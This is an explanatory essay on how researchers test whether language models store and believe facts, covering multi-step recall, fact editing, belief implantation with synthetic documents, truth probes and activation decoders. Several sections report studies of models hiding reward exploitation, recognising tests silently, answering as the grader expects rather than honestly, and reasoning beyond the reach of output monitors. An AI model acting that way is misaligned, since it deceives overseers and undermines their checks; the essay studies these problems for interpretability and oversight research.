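| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. The study is small and informal, and Astra may have skipped some steps, for instance by associating Einstein with the Danube without going through Ulm. But Astra's accuracy fell as the questions grew longer, as one would expect if it had to make most of the steps.

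*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, while GPT-5.5 can solve about half of those that take 3 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the tests, and the researchers had to add ten imaginary harder tests on which they assumed it would score zero. Many of the tasks were puzzles and mathematics problems, which are less informative about recall.

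Part of the explanation may be that Astra runs some of its layers more than once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who says that the model's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Even without extra depth, repetition would solve the problem of order. A network of 80 different layers and one that runs 40 layers twice both perform 80 layers of computation, but in the second network a fact stored in layer 10 is available again at the fiftieth step, after the model has worked out "Texas". Subramani offers much the same hypothesis, and adds that repetition passes the early layers a whole vector, which can carry far more than a single written word. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not to this design. Nobody has published a comparison of two large models that differ only in whether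 they repeat layers, which would settle the question.

### What a right answer reveals about storage

A correct answer to a well-chosen two-step question shows that the model did not store the whole answer as one memorised item. It must have retrieved something from its weights and used it as input to a further step. In the Dallas example, the intervention identifies this input as "Texas", which was in the activations. Later layers used it, and replacing it changed the answer as expected from its content.

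The model need not have used either fact as a premise. Once "Texas" is in the residual stream, the model could get to "Austin" by executing an instruction, as Cummins's expert does when an appliance won't start, without representing the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The first fact could be an instruction too, with "Texas" as its result. More steps would add more intermediate results, but each step could still be the execution of an instruction.

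Beckmann and Queloz describe a fact in a language model as a learned connection between features, such as the one from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball player". Such a connection could be seen as either a stored premise or a set of instructions. If it worked in only one direction and for only one type of question, it would be hard to call it a premise. The distinction would matter much less if, for example, a connection from "Texas" to "Austin" also helped the model to answer which state has Austin as its capital, reject the claim that Dallas is the capital of Texas, and notice a mistake on a map.

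Two-step questions can't distinguish these cases, because they use each fact once and in one direction. A better test is to change a single fact and see how many of the model's other answers change with it.

### Editing a fact and its consequences

The most direct way to change a fact is to edit the weights. In the method behind Meng's 2022 experiment with the Eiffel Tower, researchers first find the vector $k$ that represents the tower at a middle layer. A weight matrix $W$ in that layer turns $k$ into a vector that helps the model to say "Paris". The researchers calculate a vector $v$ that would make it say "Berlin" instead, and change the matrix so that it produces $v$. In simplified form, the new matrix is

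$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying it by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any other vector $q$, the output changes by $(v - Wk)$ times $\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}$. The edit therefore has a large effect on inputs similar to $k$, such as the Eiffel Tower in another sentence, and almost none on inputs that point in an unrelated direction. (The real method adds a correction that protects other facts.)

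The early results looked impressive because the edited model did more than repeat the new fact. Budding describes how it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and wrote that a visitor walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. But the prompt mentioned the tower, so the edit made the model produce ideas associated with Berlin, and the Brandenburg Gate is one of the strongest of these.

Consequences for subjects other than the edited one are a harder test. If the Eiffel Tower has moved to Berlin, Paris has lost a landmark, and someone standing on the Champ de Mars can no longer see the tower. But a question about the Champ de Mars produces a different vector $q$, for which the edited matrix gives almost the same output as it did before the edit. The method has no step that finds or updates such consequences.

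In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models with two-step questions. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, for example, the model's answer to who is married to the British prime minister should change too. The edited models recalled the new facts accurately but did very badly on questions that depended on them. Roi Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year with other kinds of consequence. If an edit adds the fact that a man has another son, the model's answers about his other children should include a new brother, but often they did not.

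These failures have at least two possible causes. A model may have memorised some of the consequences separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have partly memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, and the edit doesn't change those memories. Or the new fact may be in a layer that comes too late for the next step to use it. In both cases, the model's answers don't all depend on one record. Ramsey and colleagues more or less predicted this, although they expected it to be impossible to change one fact alone, and the edits come fairly close to doing so. The edited facts lack the other half of propositional modularity, which is the ability of a separate belief to affect everything it bears on.

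### Implanting a false belief with documents

A slower method that gives much better results is to train the target model on many varied documents that all treat a false claim as true. Researchers use a language model to write these documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and forum posts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared this method with weight editing and with stating the claim in the prompt. To measure how deeply each method implanted a claim, the paper tested whether the model used it in related contexts, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away, and whether the model kept to it when challenged and when asked to examine it critically. The paper also tested whether linear probes that separate true statements from false ones classified the claim as true.

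Prompting and weight editing did poorly at implanting facts. Training on documents often implanted facts that behaved much like the model's ordinary knowledge on all three tests. This training worked less well for claims that contradict basic facts about the world. Those claims broke down more easily under challenge, and probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned normally.

Training on documents differs from weight editing much as training on varied biographies differs from training on single ones. Documents present a fact in many forms, in both directions and next to many other topics, whereas an edit attaches it to one subject in one layer. However, a document that treats a claim as true will also mention some of its consequences. If the documents say that a new tower blocks the view from a certain park, and the model later advises photographers to avoid the park, it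 may have learned this from the text without deriving it from the tower's location. The distant estimates are better evidence of derivation because the documents are less likely to contain them. But a model that writes out its reasoning can derive them in the text after recalling the implanted fact only once.

When a model keeps to a claim after being challenged, that is also an ambiguous sign of belief, because beliefs in Cummins's sense respond to evidence. A model that keeps to a false claim when a user merely expresses doubt is acting like a person with an ordinary belief, but if it did so despite overwhelming evidence, it would be more like the chess program that keeps losing its queen. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to vary the strength of the evidence and check whether the model's confidence changes to match, for both implanted and ordinary facts.

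## Does reading information out show that the model holds it?

The experiments on implanted facts relied partly on a probe that separates true statements from false ones. When such a probe classifies a claim as true, the result may reflect something the model represents, but it may also come from clues in the claim's wording or from what the probe learned in its own training. This problem grows as the tools for reading models become more powerful. A linear probe can learn very little about the world, but the newest tools are themselves language models, which can often work out an answer that the model under study never computed.

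### Probes for truth

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on sentences labelled true or false, record the vector at the last token, and train a classifier to predict the label from it. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. Probes trained on five topics generally did well on the sixth.

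Suppose a probe trained only on sentences about animals and elements can also tell true sentences about cities from false ones. Its training data didn't include which country Lyon is in, so the probe can't be the source of that fact. Something in the activations must distinguish true sentences about cities from false ones, although it might only be that the words in the true ones occur together more often.

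In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of the six probes did worse than chance. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the probes' training data did not help much with negated sentences about science.

A probe that found negated sentences meaningless would have scored about 50 per cent. A lower score suggests that the probes responded to the claim about the earth and the sun and ignored the "not". In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation that also rescued the idea of a general representation of truth. They described the activations for a sentence as roughly

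$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,g + \tau p\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, $p$ is $+1$ for an ordinary sentence and $-1$ for a negated one, and $g$ and $s$ are fixed directions. The product $\tau p$ records whether the claim would be true without the "not".

Suppose, for illustration, that $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences will use both directions, because both separate true from false in those sentences. If it uses $g + s$, its score, apart from a constant, is $(1 + 4)\tau = 5\tau$ for ordinary sentences but $(1 - 4)\tau = -3\tau$ for negated ones, so it gets every negated sentence wrong. A probe trained on enough of both kinds can use $g$ alone and get both right. Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several families of models and reported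 94 per cent accuracy at distinguishing true from false factual statements. The earlier probes had apparently found the wrong direction in models that did represent truth.

A single direction may not work for every kind of truth. In 2024, Junteng Liu and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that using a greater variety of datasets improved performance on new tasks more than using more examples did. But Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect a model's own mistakes often failed on other datasets, and concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition therefore seems fairly likely to hold for short factual statements, but it is doubtful for the longer answers that models give in use.

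All these probes need labels, so researchers can train them only on claims they can check. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2022 with *contrast-consistent search*. Their probe reads the activations for a statement and for its negation and gives each a probability, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Neither term depends on whether the statement is true. A probe that detected only the word "not" would get a perfect score, so Burns and colleagues first subtracted the average vector of each kind of sentence. In their own tests the method was often more than 80 per cent accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a very low training loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and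 57 per cent. The probes were detecting some property other than truth that differs between a statement and its negation.

The method also can't measure how confident a model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model represents.

### When a probe does better than the model's own answers

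Some probes find the right answer more often than the model gives it. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this for factual questions. They measured knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs, each made up of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong one $b$, in which some score $S$ ranks the correct answer higher:

$$K(q) = \Pr\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The external knowledge score uses the model's output probabilities, while the internal knowledge score uses a probe on its activations. Across three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40 per cent in relative terms. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

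The probe has an advantage because it reads activations that the model computed after reading the candidate answer. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's former student could no longer recall the name Konstantin but could pick it out from a list. The weights may connect the answer to the question only when both are in the text, much as the models with the reversal curse connected Anya's birth date to her name in only one direction. So the results are good evidence that the weights contain information about the answer, but they don't show that the answer was in the model's activations while it was generating a response.

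Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report a larger gap on a different task. They classified requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs information from an outside source, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. For "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?", all three answers are no. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the model began its reply. They also gave the model the definitions and four worked examples, and asked it to classify the same requests.

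The table shows how often each method got all three labels right for Llama 3.1 8B. The misleading requests contain words that suggest a wrong label. One example is a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for.

| Method | What it reads | Labelled examples | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 1,600 | 94.02% | 60.45% |
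| Word and letter sequences | Text | 1,600 | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Word and word-pair counts | Text | 1,600 | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Prompted model | Text | 4 | 68.04% | – |

Choo and colleagues call the information "structured but silent". On 29.6 per cent of the requests in the main test, the probe got all three labels right and the prompted model did not, while the reverse happened on 3.6 per cent. Three other models showed gaps of 25 to 38 points.

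The probe's 26-point lead over the prompted model doesn't by itself show that the model represents the right labels but fails to output them. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs also beats the prompted model, by 15 points, and it doesn't use the model at all. It does better because it has 1,600 examples of how the researchers apply their labels. The classifier that reads word and letter sequences beats the prompted model by 18 points.

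The results for the separate questions fit this explanation. The probe led by only 1.2 points on whether a request changes anything in the world, a question for which the prompt gave the model a simple rule about verbs. It led by 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information. The researchers' convention is less obvious for that second question, since they count a fact as available if the model could be expected to remember it.

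The probe's lead over the text classifiers is better evidence about the activations, especially on the misleading requests. It suggests the model has already put some of the relevant information into an easily readable form, which is what matters on Kirsh's view. To test whether the model fails to express this information, researchers would have to give the probe and the model's own answers the same training, for example by fine-tuning the answers on the same 1,600 examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access and did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

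An intervention could also test the claim that a model suppresses information. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, from Oliver's Notes, mentions attention heads that lower the scores of words that have already appeared in the text. If such a head keeps a correct answer out of the output, switching it off should make that answer more likely.

### Decoders that write sentences

A probe can only detect the information its designers chose to look for. To get richer descriptions, researchers now use one language model, the *decoder*, to put the activations of another, the *target*, into words. The simplest method, Patchscopes, takes a vector from the target and inserts it into the decoder as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the decoder then continues.

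*LatentQA* instead trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. To get training examples with known answers, the researchers record activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines what the target will do. For example, if the user has told the target to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, the right answer to a question about its next reply mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced *activation oracles*, decoders of this type that also learn from more general tasks, such as reconstructing the text around an activation.

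A question can reveal its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained activation oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by up to 10 points. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

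Their main method removes the question. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a description of a few paragraphs. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, which the researchers measure as the *fraction of variance explained*:

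$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training on summaries of the text brings the pair's score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also describes a decoder that is given no question.

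Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check the descriptions its *natural language autoencoders* produce, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so reconstruction quality has to serve as a proxy for accuracy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares vectors, not claims, so a description could lead to a good reconstruction without being true.

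Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details were common in the decoder's descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, the description included a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

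The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the decoder's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and "habit" to "house". They then turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, this worked about half the time, and the model most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

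However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after random changes. Since the edit didn't mention any particular number, this is good evidence that the model used the information that the description reported.

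### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Interventions are slow, and most studies have judged decoders by whether their answers are right. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test can prove little. It used six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. The LatentQA decoder answered 64 per cent correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An ordinary copy of Llama, given only the text and the question, had the same score. With another model, Ministral, using the text alone gave 68 per cent, compared with 61 for the decoder.

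A decoder has no direct access to the text but may be able to recover it from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama matched or beat the LatentQA decoder on four of the six sets. A decoder could therefore get its score by recovering "Japan" from the activations and using its own knowledge that Japan uses the yen.

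To separate the decoder's knowledge from the target's, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of people who don't exist, which the decoder had not seen. In one version, the details fitted stereotypes about each person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details between people. In a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table gives the LatentQA decoder's accuracy for three of the six details they tested.

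| Detail | Fits the name | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Favourite music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The zeros are striking because the target had learned the made-up details. They may partly reflect vocabulary, since a decoder can hardly name a food it has never encountered. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its details are ordinary. In that version, the decoder's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

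Li and colleagues then taught the decoder about a larger set of made-up people. The LatentQA decoder averaged 24 per cent across the six details when the target had also learned about these people, and 27 per cent when the target had not. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each detail had at most ten possible values, but whether the target had learned about the people made no visible difference to the score.

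This may also help explain a result in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which compared decoders built from the target model with decoders built from a different model. Decoders built from the target almost always did better on facts, but the two kinds were about equally good at describing the gist of a text. The paper attributes this to related models having more compatible activations. But a decoder built from the target also shares the target's factual knowledge, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

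The best control so far keeps the text and the decoder fixed and changes only the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. The decoder, which came from the original model before this fine-tuning, gave three different answers on exactly the same text. The text and the decoder's own knowledge were the same each time, so the differences must have come from the activations.

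Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, that decoders usually keep working on lightly fine-tuned copies of their target model. Their decoders were better than a method without access to the activations at detecting whether narrow training had made a model misbehave more widely, but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

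Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive result is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in the models that grade AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent with access to the decoder could discover why the model behaved this way without seeing any of its training data, and the decoder sometimes named the Oxford study. But the decoder had started as a copy of this model, so it could have produced the name from its own weights. This matters to anyone who claims that a particular activation represented the study, though not to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned. Running the same decoder on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku would help determine whether the name came from the activations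 or the decoder's weights.

### Has the model drawn the conclusion itself?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a tool that reads activations can outperform one that reads the conversation only on information that is in the activations and can't be obtained from the text, such as a secret from fine-tuning. That is right if the aim is to learn facts about the world, but researchers often want to know whether the *model* has drawn a conclusion. Anyone who reads the story about Anna and the cup can work out what she believes, but they can't tell from the story whether the model had worked this out before it was asked.

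The same problem arises when researchers ask whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Many tests look artificial, so a decoder that recovered the text could infer that it described a test even if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and checked whether any mentioned an evaluation. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses had such a description, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 per cent, and the sessions with such descriptions were about designing evaluations.

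The descriptions mentioned evaluations less often, or no more often, after the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. This could happen if the decoder tracks the model's own representation that it is being tested, but also if the decoder infers this from the text, since the rewriting changed the text. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the descriptions changed accordingly in all six evaluations. This shows that the decoder responds to that direction, but not that the model represented being tested before the researchers changed its activations.

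Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their decoder sees only one activation at a time, so it can infer less on its own than a reader with the whole conversation. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this, finding that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question.

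Such checks matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

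### Training a model to report what it believes

If a model's answers reliably revealed what it represents, nobody would need to read its activations. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training such a model and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

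One example from Friedl and colleagues is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. Suppose the engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss some subtle errors in later code. A model that gives its own best judgement and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will give the same answers and receive the same rewards throughout training. Their answers will differ only on code that the engineer gets wrong. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an *evaluation simulator*.

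They define honesty by comparing an answer with the model's own probabilities. If the model observes $o$, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the probabilities in the model's picture of the world. An honest answer can be false. A referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call reports an honest best guess. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, honest and true answers coincide, so rewarding true answers is a reasonable idea as long as someone can check them.

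The impossibility result rests on these assumptions:

- The feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, and it rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one other situation.
- The training method is *indifferent* between models that perform optimally in every training situation, so it could produce any of them.

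The evaluation simulator performs optimally in every training situation, so a training method that selects only for performance may produce it. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, the problem is worse, because honest answers then earn less reward and every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Real models may not share our concepts, which would make the problem harder, so these assumptions don't weaken the result.

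The argument depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions that earn equal reward. The theorem shows that dishonest models are possible, but not how likely they are. Real training methods favour some equally rewarded solutions over others. If honest reporting is easier to learn than predicting an evaluator, training might usually produce it. But a language model has already learned a great deal about how people judge things, so learning to predict the evaluator might take little extra training.

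Developers can also use feedback that depends on more than behaviour, and the theorem doesn't apply to such feedback. Two models that give the same answers may have different activations, so a method that takes activations into account can treat them differently. For example, developers could reward a model when its answers agree with a truth probe. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods but don't propose a solution.

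But a truth probe has a version of the same problem. Its labels come from people, so "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" apply to the same examples in the probe's training data, and the probe could learn to detect either. A model trained against the probe might also learn activations that satisfy it without becoming more honest. Contrast-consistent search and natural language autoencoders don't need labels for truth, but wrong answers can also satisfy their training objectives, as the probes on LLaMA 30b and the invented Korean chronicle show.

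Even without a guarantee that a method works, researchers can measure how often it fails by planting information in a model and trying to extract it. The secret words and the fictional Oxford study are both examples. In each case, the researchers know what the model learned even though its answers conceal it. The results will apply to real cases only if models hold what they learn in ordinary training in much the same form as planted information.
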